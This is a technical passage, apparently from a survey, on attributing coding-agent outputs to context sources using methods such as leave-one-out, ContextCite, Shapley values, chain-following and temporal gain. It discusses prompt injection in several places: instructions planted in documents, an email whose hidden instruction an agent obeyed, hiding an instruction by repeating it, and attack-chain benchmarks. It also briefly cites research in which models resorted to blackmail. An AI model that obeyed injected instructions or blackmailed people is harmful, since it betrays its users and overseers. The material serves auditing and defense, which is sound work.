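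The third way to reduce computation is to have a smaller model do the scoring. This proxy computes the probability of the large model's recorded output with and without each source. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. Proxies from other model families did somewhat worse. The proxy can also shortlist sources for the large model to score. When the 8-billion-parameter model picked ten sentences, they included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

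Together, the three methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast as the exact version, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer. Liu and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by comparing the rankings with sentences that people had marked as important. They used mean average precision, which is higher when the marked sentences rank nearer the top. At a 300-fold speed-up, it was 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out.

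A 300-fold saving would reduce the 12.8 million tokens above to the equivalent of about 43,000. But the contexts in these tests averaged between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens, and each came with a question that a few passages could answer. It is an open question whether a small model can still rank sources correctly when the text is 50 times as long and the output is a code edit.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the number of sources. Their method gives each source a removal setting from 0, where the source is fully present, to 1, where the model can't attend to it. Values in between reduce the source's weight. A single backward pass computes how the log-probability responds to a slight change in each setting. A slight change can be a poor guide to full removal,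 so the method adds correction terms, which it estimates from the response to random combinations of settings. For an error of *ε*, the number of runs grows as √log(1/*ε*)/*ε*, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better.

The guarantee holds only if the correction terms shrink quickly from each order to the next, a condition called stability. There is little evidence so far that real models satisfy it. The experiment used one prompt and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, with twelve passages, one of which held the answer. The terms did shrink, but the researchers had first set the decisive passage aside and measured its removal directly. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that for twelve passages, simply removing each one may be faster.

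### Accuracy on real programs

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a field test, comparing methods on 4,918 input-output pairs from model calls in open-source programs. They used each method to predict whether the input reached the output, then compared the predictions with the judges' labels described earlier. They set each method's cut-off using a separate, older set of calls.

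The measure is Macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for each possible answer, "reaches" and "does not reach". Each F1 score combines how often the method is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 therefore counts the rare answer, "does not reach", as heavily as the common one. Conservative merge, which links everything, gets about 93 on "reaches" and 0 on "does not reach", so its Macro-F1 is about 47.

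| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| ContextCite (32 runs) | 76.6 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| Replacement | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 78.7 |

A score of 78 is well above 47 but still allows many errors. Suppose 130 of 1,000 links are spurious, about the same share as in these calls. A method that discards 130 links, 80 spurious and 50 real, scores about 78 but keeps 50 spurious links. Other mixtures of errors give the same score, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When Xu and colleagues set the cut-offs so that each method wrongly discarded only about 1% of real links, leave-one-out discarded 13.2–18.9% of the spurious ones and ContextCite 14.6–18.8%. At those rates, a session with 925 spurious edges would still have at least 750.

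Replacement, in the last row, swaps the input for a plausible alternative instead of deleting it. In the example session, this would mean renaming the constant in `config.py` to `SERVER_PORT` and checking whether the recorded `PORT` becomes unlikely. Replacement beat both forms of removal on three of the four models. But another language model has to write the alternatives, which took a median of 16 seconds and about 1.5 cents for each input. The alternative also has to differ in a way that affects the output. In 84 cases on Qwen3-8B, the first replacement value left the output unchanged, but another value changed it. Leave-one-out found 46.4% of those 84 links, and ContextCite found 61.9%.

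This comparison is poorly suited to showing ContextCite's strength. The calls had fewer than two labelled inputs on average, and two inputs allow only four possible masks, so most of the 32 runs are repeats. The comparison also doesn't test the long contexts of an agent session, where there are many sources and ContextCite's advantage of needing few runs matters most.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests removal on a harder task, telling whether a value in an answer came from a passage in the context or from the model's training. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen value from the context scores higher than a randomly chosen value from training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507 with 64 runs per claim, while leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. The paper's explanation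 is that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate value at once, and a model that can get the same value from another passage or from memory will still produce it.

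## Inputs that repeat or depend on one another

The example session now includes the README, which the last section left out because it repeats the port number. After editing `client.py`, the agent makes a second write, a commit with the message "Connect on port 8443 instead of 8080". The number `8443` appears twice in the context, in `config.py` and in the README. If a program deletes either file, the model can still copy the number from the other, so the probability of `8443` barely changes. Leave-one-out therefore scores both files at about zero, and the record shows no source for the number.

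### Repeated facts

Xu and colleagues prove a general result about prompts that contain two or more interchangeable copies of some content. If the output depends only on whether at least one copy remains, then removing any single copy has no effect, and the output changes only if every copy is removed.

To see how much this matters in practice, they built 400 groups of prompts. Within a group, the prompts differed in whether they contained zero, one or two extra copies of a value, and each prompt also contained an unrelated distractor. The test was whether a method scored the original value above the distractor, in groups where the output kept the value every time. With no extra copies, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 92.9–96.6 on a scale where 50 is chance. With two extra copies the results were much worse:

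| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 67.1 | 54.0 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| ContextCite | 90.4 | 64.9 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Replacement | 91.8 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 90.4 |

Copies are common in ordinary documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. For about a fifth of the questions, they found that a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the annotators had marked. For questions about financial reports, it was 54%. Agent sessions may well contain more copies, since agents reopen files and search results repeat lines from those files.

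Yuan and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid the marked place. When the fact also appeared elsewhere, four models still answered correctly 76–94% of the time. When they hid every known copy, the figure fell to 20–53%. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large. Hiding one place tests whether the model needed that place, and hiding all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read, so removal can't justify drawing an edge from the commit message to `config.py` alone.

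Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. In their usual example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because the other would still have burned the forest. The 2005 definition in *Causes and Explanations* also considers contingencies, such as the arsonist never dropping the match. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains, the fire does depend on the lightning under that contingency, so the lightning is a cause, and so is the match by the same reasoning. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) instead treats the lightning and the match as parts of one joint cause, with neither a cause by itself.

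For the commit message, the earlier definition gives two edges and the later one gives a single link to the pair. If the README turns out to be wrong, a clean-up that follows the two edges would flag the commit message for review, whereas the link to the pair shows that `config.py` would have supported the number anyway.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated information should get no credit. Their score measures only the information that a source adds to the rest of the context, so two exact copies both get zero. They worry that crediting every copy gives a false impression that several independent sources agree, which an attacker could exploit by repeating an instruction. In a provenance record, though, giving both copies zero is more dangerous, because an attacker could hide an instruction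 by pasting it twice. The formula also doesn't fit their own example, in which a traveller turns left after two people give the same directions. They want the first person to get most of the credit, but the formula gives neither person any.

### Sources that matter only together

In the opposite case, two sources have an effect only when both are present. Suppose the agent's model types plain numbers unless a rule forbids it, unlike the model in the last section, which often imported constants without being told. It then needs both `AGENTS.md` and `config.py` to start the import line in `client.py`. Without the rule it types 8443, and without `config.py` it has no constant to import. With invented probabilities, the two cases look like this:

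| Output | Sources | Both present | Only one present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `8443` in the commit message | `config.py`, README | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Start of the import line | `config.py`, `AGENTS.md` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out detects that the import line depends on both files. Removing either one cuts the line's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, so each file scores ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 ≈ 2.9 nats. The two scores add up to 5.9 nats, twice the effect of removing both files, so they aren't shares of the total effect.

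A linear formula like ContextCite's has one weight per source, so it can't represent an effect that requires two sources together. Fitted to all four combinations of files, without the lasso penalty, it gives every source in the table a weight of 2.9 logits. Only the constant differs between the two outputs, so the weights can't show whether either file is enough or both are needed. The formula also mispredicts the probability of the import line, giving 0.81 with both files and 0.19 with one, when the true values are 0.95 and 0.05.

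The weights also shrink as the group grows. With five copies of a fact, each copy matters only when the other four are masked, which happens in one random mask in 16. Its weight drops to about 0.4, and lasso may set it to zero. The same arithmetic applies to five sources that must all be present.

One remedy is to add terms for combinations. With *v*₁ and *v*₂ equal to 1 when a source is present, these formulas fit the table exactly:

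```
import line:     logit = -2.9 + 5.9*v1*v2
commit message:  logit = -2.9 + 5.9*v1 + 5.9*v2 - 5.9*v1*v2
```

The product term is positive for partners and negative for substitutes. *SPEX* (2025) estimates such terms without listing every combination, which works because nearly all the terms are zero. On inputs too long for exhaustive methods, it predicted the model's behaviour much better than methods that give each input a single score. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way term joined exactly the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. According to the follow-up paper *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX was the first robust method of this kind to handle about 1,000 inputs.

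### Removing groups and averaging over orders

Two other remedies use only simple scores. The next table compares them with leave-one-out and with a test that gives the model one of the two sources at a time, using the same invented probabilities.

| Method | `config.py` and README, for `8443` | `config.py` and `AGENTS.md`, for the import line |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 2.9 each |
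| Each source alone | 2.9 each | 0 each |
| Removing both | 2.9 for the pair | 2.9 for the pair |
| Shapley value | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

Removing both files finds the influence in either case, but the program has to know which files to group. A session with 40 sources has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. For repeated facts, a program can look for the copies first. Yuan and colleagues automated this search and closed 78% of the gap between hiding one place and hiding every annotated copy. A cruder rule, which hid every place where the key words or number appeared, lowered the models' accuracy at least as far but covered three times the area. In code, a string search would work well for `8443` but not for `true`.

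*Cited but Unused* tested whether removing the entire context, the largest possible group, could show whether the model had used the context or its memory. The AUROC was 0.619–0.751, only somewhat better than leave-one-out. The model's memory is in effect another copy of the fact, and no ablation of the context can remove it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are sources, and *v*(*S*) is the log-probability of the write when only the sources in the set *S* are present. The program adds the sources to an empty context one at a time and notes how much each raises *v*. A source's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

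φ(*i*) = average over orders of [*v*(sources before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(sources before *i*)]

Two files can be added in two orders. For the commit message, `config.py` adds 2.9 if it comes first and nothing if the README is already there, so it averages 1.5. For the import line, it adds nothing if it comes first and 2.9 if `AGENTS.md` is already there, so it again averages 1.5. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and both kinds of pair get credit.

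But they can't tell the two kinds apart, whereas Halpern's measure of responsibility can. In the forest fire example in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), the lightning and the match each have responsibility 1/2 if either would have started the fire alone, and 1 if the fire needed both.

Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset of sources, which means 64 runs for six sources, 1,024 for ten and about a trillion for 40. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of the sources, with one run per source in each order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the sampling error. If *v* is a probability instead of its logarithm, the bound implies that estimating the values of 40 sources to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, could take about 1,500 orders, or 59,000 runs. That is a worst case, and far fewer often suffice.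 Chen and colleagues avoid these runs by replacing the language model with a small network trained on sentences that people marked as evidence. Its scores therefore reflect relevance to a question, not what led a particular model to write something.

### Measurements on retrieved documents

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, computed exact Shapley values for 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten documents per question. They then tried every combination of documents to find the two to five whose joint removal hurt the answer most. On one dataset, the top-ranked documents by Shapley value overlapped with that set by 70–80%, depending on the model and the size of the set. The overlap was 65–73% for ContextCite with 32 runs, 73–82% for ContextCite with 100 runs, and 52–62% for leave-one-out. So for ten documents, ContextCite's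 linear fit used a tenth of the runs and did about as well as exact Shapley values.

In their smaller tests, Nematov and colleagues asked about invented places so that the model could not answer from memory. When two documents stated the same fact, the first always scored higher, even after the researchers swapped them, which they call a position bias. In the example they print, however, the answer also followed the wording of whichever document came first, so the higher score may have been correct.

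When an answer required two steps, every method gave most of the credit to the second document. In one case, the first document named a planet's most popular actor and the second stated her salary. The salary is easy to guess from the second document alone, which probably explains the first document's low score. A rule in `AGENTS.md` could lose credit to `config.py` in the same way.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reduces the computation by measuring how well each document supports the answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates each document's support for each point. The value of a set of documents is the sum, over the points, of the best rating in the set, and exact Shapley values for this formula can be computed by sorting. If two documents rate 1.0 and 0.8 on a point, they split the first 0.8 equally and the better one keeps the remaining 0.2, for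 scores of 0.6 and 0.4. On one dataset this used 5.4% of the tokens that full Shapley values needed, while the leading approximation, KernelSHAP, used 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. Support is a reasonable basis for paying publishers fairly, which is the paper's goal. A derivation edge needs evidence of influence, which this method doesn't provide because it never reruns the model that wrote the answer.

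### Searching for the few sources that matter

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original model and reduces the number of sources to score. It looks for the *K* texts that contributed most to an output, with *K* usually 5. It splits the context into slightly more than *K* groups, estimates a Shapley value for each group, discards all but the top *K*, halves those and repeats until each group holds a single text. With 200 texts, that takes six rounds and 58 runs per random order, compared with 200 runs for scoring every text. Later runs are also shorter because the discarded groups are no longer in the context.

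If a text matters only when it is added after its partner, averaging its gains over different orders lowers its score. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of each group's gains. It also runs the search with leave-one-out scores and with scores for each group on its own, then keeps each text's highest score.

Wang and colleagues' main test is hard for methods that remove one passage at a time. They planted the same malicious instruction at five places in documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words, split the documents into 100-word passages and had each method pick five. The share of picked passages that contained the instruction was 17–21% for leave-one-out, 72–90% for ContextCite with 500 runs and 94–98% for TracLLM. Shapley values from 20 random orders did about as well as TracLLM but took 28 to 71 minutes per output, compared with 6 to 11 minutes for TracLLM.

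Testing each passage alone also scored 94–98%, in about five seconds, because any one copy of the instruction was enough for the attack to work. When the attack needed two texts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to answer with it, this method found only 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

The paper's proof guarantees that the search finds every responsible text if *K* is large enough and either any one of the texts is sufficient or all of them are necessary. Ordinary writes mix these conditions. For example, the commit message needs the user's request and either `config.py` or the README, which the proof doesn't cover. The program also returns *K* texts even when fewer were responsible. With a single planted instruction, about three-quarters of the passages it returned were not responsible, and each would have become a spurious edge.

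### Contexts with holes

All these removals compare the real context with a shortened one, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose a program deletes the contents of `CHANGELOG.md` but leaves the agent's request to open it. The context now contains a request with no reply, so the model may be most likely to open the file again. The probability of editing `client.py` would then fall, and the changelog would get a positive score although nothing in it influenced the edit. Deleting the request as well avoids this, unless the agent later mentioned the file. Random masks make the problem worse, because each run drops about half the context.

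The score for a late span of the edit, such as `PORT`, is more reliable than the score for making the edit at all. By that point teacher forcing has put the first half of the edit in place, so the model can no longer reopen a file instead.

Replacing an input instead of deleting it keeps the prompt complete. Xu and colleagues adapted this method from software testing, where a tool changes an input to see which values inside a program change with it. Of the removal and replacement methods they tested, it also held up best on duplicated content, probably because a changed copy contradicts the others. If the README says 9443 and `config.py` says 8443, the conflict can lower the probability the model gives the recorded number, whereas deleting the README leaves no conflict. But the contradiction can also draw the model's attention to a README it ignored when the copies agreed, so a drop in that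 probability shows only that the README could have affected the number.

A program can change the number to 9443 in both files, which tests whether the write depends on that fact without making the files contradict each other. Putting a different number in each would show which file the model follows when they disagree, but not which one it took the number from when they agreed.

Rules are harder to replace than numbers. The replacement for "never type settings inline" in `AGENTS.md` could be an instruction to type them inline, to read them from environment variables, or to follow some unrelated convention. The score for `AGENTS.md` depends on which replacement is used, so the score means little unless the replacement is stored with it.

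## Influence that passes through the agent's own text

In a longer version of the example session, the agent opens `config.py` and remarks, "The port is 8443, set as `PORT` in `config.py`." It then spends twenty steps on other work before it edits `client.py` and commits the change. If a program deletes `config.py` from the context but keeps the remark, the model can still copy the name and the number from the remark. The probability of the edit barely changes, so leave-one-out gives the file a score near zero.

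The README caused a similar problem by repeating the port number, but it would contain that number whatever the agent did. The remark exists only because the agent read `config.py`, so if that file is wrong, the remark and the edit are wrong too. A record that links the edit only to the remark would hide the edit's dependence on `config.py`.

The file has a small direct effect on the edit, which is its effect when all the later text stays fixed, and a large total effect, which includes the effect of everything it led the agent to write along the way. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures both kinds of effect for single sentences of a model's reasoning. To measure a sentence's total effect, it has the model regenerate its text many times from that sentence on. To measure the direct effect, it keeps the text fixed and blocks later tokens from attending to the sentence. Leave-one-out and ContextCite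 measure only direct effects, so they can miss the influence of a file that the agent had already put into its own words.

An analyst can recover the missing influence by recording each step's direct edges and following the chain, by deleting the file together with everything that came from it, or by rerunning the session from the moment the agent read the file.

### Following the chain

Following the chain treats the remark as an item in the record, with an edge back to `config.py` and another from the edit to the remark. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, automate the search, starting from a chosen passage of the agent's output:

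1. Score every earlier turn for its direct effect on the passage, using any attribution method, and keep at most the top three.
2. If a kept turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If the agent wrote it, score the turns before it in the same way, with that whole turn as the new target.
4. If it is a tool result, go to the agent's request that produced it and continue from there. The log already records this link, so it needs no scoring.

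The search goes at most eight links deep and drops any link that scores below 85% of the best link from the same turn.

In one example from Tang and colleagues, an airline agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim is based on the agent's earlier remark about eligibility, which combined the customer's illness with a field in the booking record. Scoring the whole conversation in a single pass gives the most credit to the tool result that confirmed the cancellation, even though that result doesn't mention insurance. They call this failure provenance collapse.

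The test of the search covered 3,970 passages from 685 conversations in which agents used tools. On the longer conversations, a single pass with ContextCite found 22–28% of the original sources, depending on the scoring model, and following the chain found 76–80%. With two attention-based scorers, the average rose from 18% to 87%.

A single pass with attention scores found fewer of the sources that were more links away or more turns back. Among sources at most four turns back, it found 59–65% of those one link away but only 21–30% of those two or three links away. Among sources one link away, it found only 19–32% of those ten or more turns back.

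The links were less accurate than the sources they led to. ContextCite with the chain search averaged 48.6 out of 100 on the longer conversations, using a score that penalizes both missed and spurious links. Language models also drew the reference graphs, and three of the researchers reviewed a sample. The scores therefore measure agreement with those annotations and don't establish cause. The longer conversations averaged about 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of the length of a long coding session.

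Treating each turn as one unit also creates spurious edges. Suppose the agent's remark had been "The port is 8443, and the changelog doesn't mention connections." The edit depends on the remark, and the remark depends on the changelog, so the search would link the edit to the changelog even if the edit used only the port number. To avoid this, the record needs to include which words of the remark the edit used, and the search needs to trace only those words further back. Tang and colleagues leave this finer tracing to future work. The example also shows why it is sensible that PROV doesn't make derivation transitive.

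The number of candidate edges grows too. With 40 reads and 25 writes, the agent makes 65 requests, and each may depend on any earlier tool result and any earlier text of its own. That gives 65 × 64 = 4,160 candidate edges, not counting those from the user's request and the standing rules. Tracing only the writes gives 1,300. A harness could save work by tracing a write only when someone asks about it, if it has kept the exact prompts.

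### Multiplying influence along the path

A chain of yes-or-no links doesn't show how much of the edit goes back to each file. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, calculate this by multiplying the strengths of the links. They score every earlier piece of text for its direct influence on each generated piece, set negative scores to zero, and scale the scores for each generated piece so that they add up to 1. These shares form a matrix *A*. The total influence is then

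*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix and each further power of *A* adds the paths that are one link longer. With invented shares, the example looks like this:

| Generated text | Request | `config.py` | Test log | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | 0.1 | 0.9 | not yet read | – |
| Edit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The test log's direct share is three times that of `config.py`. Adding the path through the remark raises the share of `config.py` to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. The test log stays at 0.3, and the request gets 0.06.

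In tests on multi-step reasoning with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this approach improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports the same fault in models that reason about images. Methods that follow only a few links give strong credit to the intermediate reasoning but little to the image behind it. The paper also addresses this by adding up all the paths.

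The totals can rank the sources of one edit, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.2 would mean different things for different edits. Every row adds up to 1, so the files split a full share even for a word the model would have written without any context. Setting negative scores to zero also removes any source that made the text less likely.

### Deleting everything that came from a file

An analyst could also delete `config.py` together with every later passage that depends on it, then use teacher forcing to measure how much the probability of the edit falls. But the analyst must already know which passages depend on the file. A search for `8443` and `PORT` would find the remark but miss a sentence such as "So the client is the side that's wrong", which the agent might not have written without the file.

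Influence of this kind can build up without leaving any obvious trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the same question with no hint, followed by the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more sentences they carried over, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. Deleting the hint, or every sentence that mentions it, would therefore leave much of its influence in place.

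Another problem with deleting the agent's remarks and letting the model continue is that the model may write the same thing again. Macar and colleagues resample a passage until its content stays out of the rest of the reasoning, and count the attempts needed. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, single sentences seemed to have fairly uniform effects until the researchers kept their content out altogether. Sentences that formed the plan then stood out. In the example session, the agent could reproduce a deleted remark about the port by reading `config.py` again.

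The analyst could delete all the agent's later text to be safe, but that removes most of the session and makes the edit improbable whichever file is being tested.

### Rerunning the session from the read

Rerunning the agent avoids the search for descendants. The analyst restores the session to the moment before the agent opened `config.py`, supplies an altered file and lets the agent continue. Everything the agent writes from then on takes the altered file into account, so comparing the two runs captures the total effect of the change.

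*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that runs this kind of test to find the step that caused an agent to fail. It can replace a tool result, force a different action, edit the context, swap the model, or have the same model choose again at a given step. It then runs the session forward several times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

Chance makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose the agent imports the constant in 70% of runs and types the number in the other 30%, and it imported the constant in the recorded run. If the analyst reruns the session from the point where the agent opened the changelog, without changing anything, the agent will type the number in about 30% of the reruns. The changelog then seems to have affected the result, although it had no influence.

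Shah handles this by attributing the outcome to the latest step at which resampling still changes it by more than chance would explain. Here, that rule identifies the step where the model began the import line, but not which file led to it. To test a file, an analyst would need two sets of reruns from the same point, one with the original file and one with an altered version. Reliably distinguishing a 70% rate from a 60% rate takes about 350 reruns per set, although a dozen would reveal a very strong influence.

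Shah's published tests use small artificial systems with known causes. When a failure required two bad steps together, Shah's tool gave them nearly equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, harmless step almost none. These tests show that the calculation works, but they don't measure its accuracy on real agents. Shah's tool also doesn't cover agent tools with side effects. A coding agent's files can be restored from a snapshot, but a sent email or a change to a live database is harder to undo.

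Rerunning the agent also doesn't show the path from an input to an edit, and the new run may never produce the same edit, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a match. Following the chain of direct edges therefore suits a provenance record better, and reruns can be reserved for checking a few important edges.

### Revealing the history step by step

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, keep the recorded text and avoid reruns by adding the history back in the order in which it arrived. They divide the session into components *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, each of which is a user message, a tool result or something the agent wrote. For the recorded action *a*, they calculate

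ψ(*i*) = log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, …, *Cᵢ*)

g(*i*) = ψ(*i*) − ψ(*i* − 1)

The temporal gain g(*i*) is the rise in the action's log-probability when component *i* appears. The table uses invented probabilities to compare it with leave-one-out for the first `PORT` in the edit.

| Component, in order | Probability once revealed | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.04 | – | 0 |
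| `AGENTS.md` | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |
| `config.py` | 0.85 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Agent's remark | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| README, changelog, test log | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Temporal gain credits `config.py` because the file entered the context before the remark did. It also takes little compute. Each prefix of the session extends the one before, so a program that reuses earlier computation reads the context once and scores the action after each component. For a 200,000-token session with 130 components and a 500-token edit, this means processing about 265,000 tokens, compared with 6.4 million for 64 random masks.

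The weakness of temporal gain is that credit depends on the order in which inputs enter the context. If the agent had opened the README before `config.py`, credit for the number in the commit message would have gone to the README. When two files matter only together, all the credit goes to the later one. `AGENTS.md` usually sits at the start of the context, so a rule that needs `config.py` to take effect would get no credit for the import line, however closely the model followed it. Temporal gain uses one of the orders that a Shapley value averages over. Using the order that actually occurred is reasonable for finding where a piece of information first came in, but it systematically gives standing instructions too little credit.

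After finding the components with the largest gains, Qian and colleagues score each sentence *s* inside them. With *C* as the history up to and including the component, the score is the sum of two terms:

Drop(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *C*) − log *p*(*a* | *C* without *s*)

Hold(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | *C*)

Drop tests whether the sentence was necessary, and Hold tests whether it was enough by itself. Adding the two cancels the log *p*(*a* | *C*) terms and leaves log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | *C* without *s*), which compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This probably favours text that the action copies. The line `PORT = 8443` makes an import of `PORT` fairly likely even with no other context, whereas "never type settings inline" gives the model no name to import.

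The evidence comes from eight sessions, seven of them designed by the researchers. Llama-3.1-70B both acted as the agent and did the attribution. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method's top-scoring sentence was one of these in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages match 15 and 13 cases out of 16, so the difference may be two cases. The comparison covers only sentences inside components that the method had already picked, and the evidence for its choice of components comes from case studies.

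Several of those case studies are convincing. When an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, the email had the highest gain. Another agent failed to find a report and wrote a training manual anyway, citing "alternative sources". In that case the user's request, which described the report in detail, had the highest gain.

But in one case, the credit still went to the agent's own text. A user told a fitness agent about a knee injury, and the agent replied with a gentler training plan. When the user later asked to train legs again, the agent recommended low-impact exercises. Its earlier reply had the highest gain, ahead of the user's report of the injury. A complete record would also need an edge from the reply to the report.

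### Scores on near, distant and chained causes

A much larger test came from Huawei in August 2026. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,351 sessions from three existing collections, all of which include attacks on agents. The agent did what the user wanted in 409 sessions, did something unsafe in 532, and refused in 410. The researchers annotated the sessions with help from a language model and checked the labels with automatic tests and human review.

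The benchmark has two tasks. The first is to rank the single component that the annotators chose as the root cause above all others. The second, used only for unsafe actions, is to recover the other steps involved. These steps form an attack chain, which spread the attacker's influence through the session, or an execution chain, through which the agent carried out the harmful action. The table averages the published results over all sessions of each kind.

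| What the method had to find | Sessions | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause, just before the action | 511 | 45% | 92% |
| Root cause, further back | 838 | 32% | 30% |
| Steps in an attack chain | 127 | 37% | 23% |
| Steps in an execution chain | 214 | 42% | 77% |

The root-cause percentage is how often the method ranked the right component first. The chain percentage is the average share of the annotated steps that appeared in the method's top three.

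Leave-one-out did very well on causes just before the action and badly on those further back. The contrast between the two chains fits this pattern, since execution steps tend to be close to the action and attack steps further back. The scores for near causes are somewhat inflated, because 117 of those sessions typically had only two components to choose from, and both methods were always right on them. Without those sessions, leave-one-out scores 90% and temporal gain 29%.

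For distant causes, accuracy varied widely with what the agent did, which the averages don't show. When the agent did what the user wanted, temporal gain found the distant cause in 47% of sessions. Leave-one-out found it in 12%, about what random guessing would achieve. The cause of these actions is often the user's request, and by the time the agent acts, its own earlier steps probably contain enough of the request that removing the original has little effect. For refusals, temporal gain found the cause in 13% of sessions and leave-one-out in 45%. Refusals often use stock wording, which may become likely as soon as any earlier component looks suspicious.

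Each session has exactly one annotated root cause, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some sessions have other plausible explanations. A method that ranks `AGENTS.md` above `config.py` might be marked wrong even though both files influenced the edit. Even so, a method that identifies the root cause in fewer than a third of distant cases can't supply derivation edges by itself.

### Summaries, memory and subagents

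When an agent remarks on a file, the original file stays in the context, but after a harness compacts a long session, the files can influence later writes only through the summary. If the harness records only that one call used the whole session and generated the summary, every later write is attributed to every earlier source, and the record is as uninformative as a conservative merge.

The remedy is to attribute each sentence of the summary to its sources, using the exact prompt of the call that wrote it. One set of runs covers all the sentences, so this takes about as much compute as attributing a single late write. A later write that draws on one sentence of the summary then inherits only that sentence's sources.

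Summaries can also influence writes by what they leave out. If a summary omits the rule in `AGENTS.md` and the agent later types 8443 into another file, the lapse can't be traced to any source in the context. The harness could list the sources that contributed to no sentence of the summary, which would at least show that the rule was left out.

Agents can also save notes in a memory store and retrieve them days later in another session. The second session's log shows where the note was stored but not which document it came from. NeuroTaint, an auditing system Cai and colleagues built to trace untrusted content, keeps that information in a provenance graph that spans sessions. Each node is a tool call, stored with its arguments and session. Labels record each piece of data's source, when it entered, and a confidence score.

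When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the note's labels beside it in the memory store. NeuroTaint writes the whole graph to disk at the end of the session and loads it when the next session starts. Retrieving the note restores its labels.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores a confidential forecast of $84.6 million in revenue for a project called Atlas. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the note and puts the figure in a report. The restored label connects the report to the original document, which a tracker that restarts with each session could not do.

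Restoring a note's label doesn't show that the note influenced anything. NeuroTaint checks for influence when the agent takes a sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a file. It compares text and, if that fails, asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source. It found 28 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents in Cai and colleagues' benchmark, and repeated paraphrasing was one reason for its misses.

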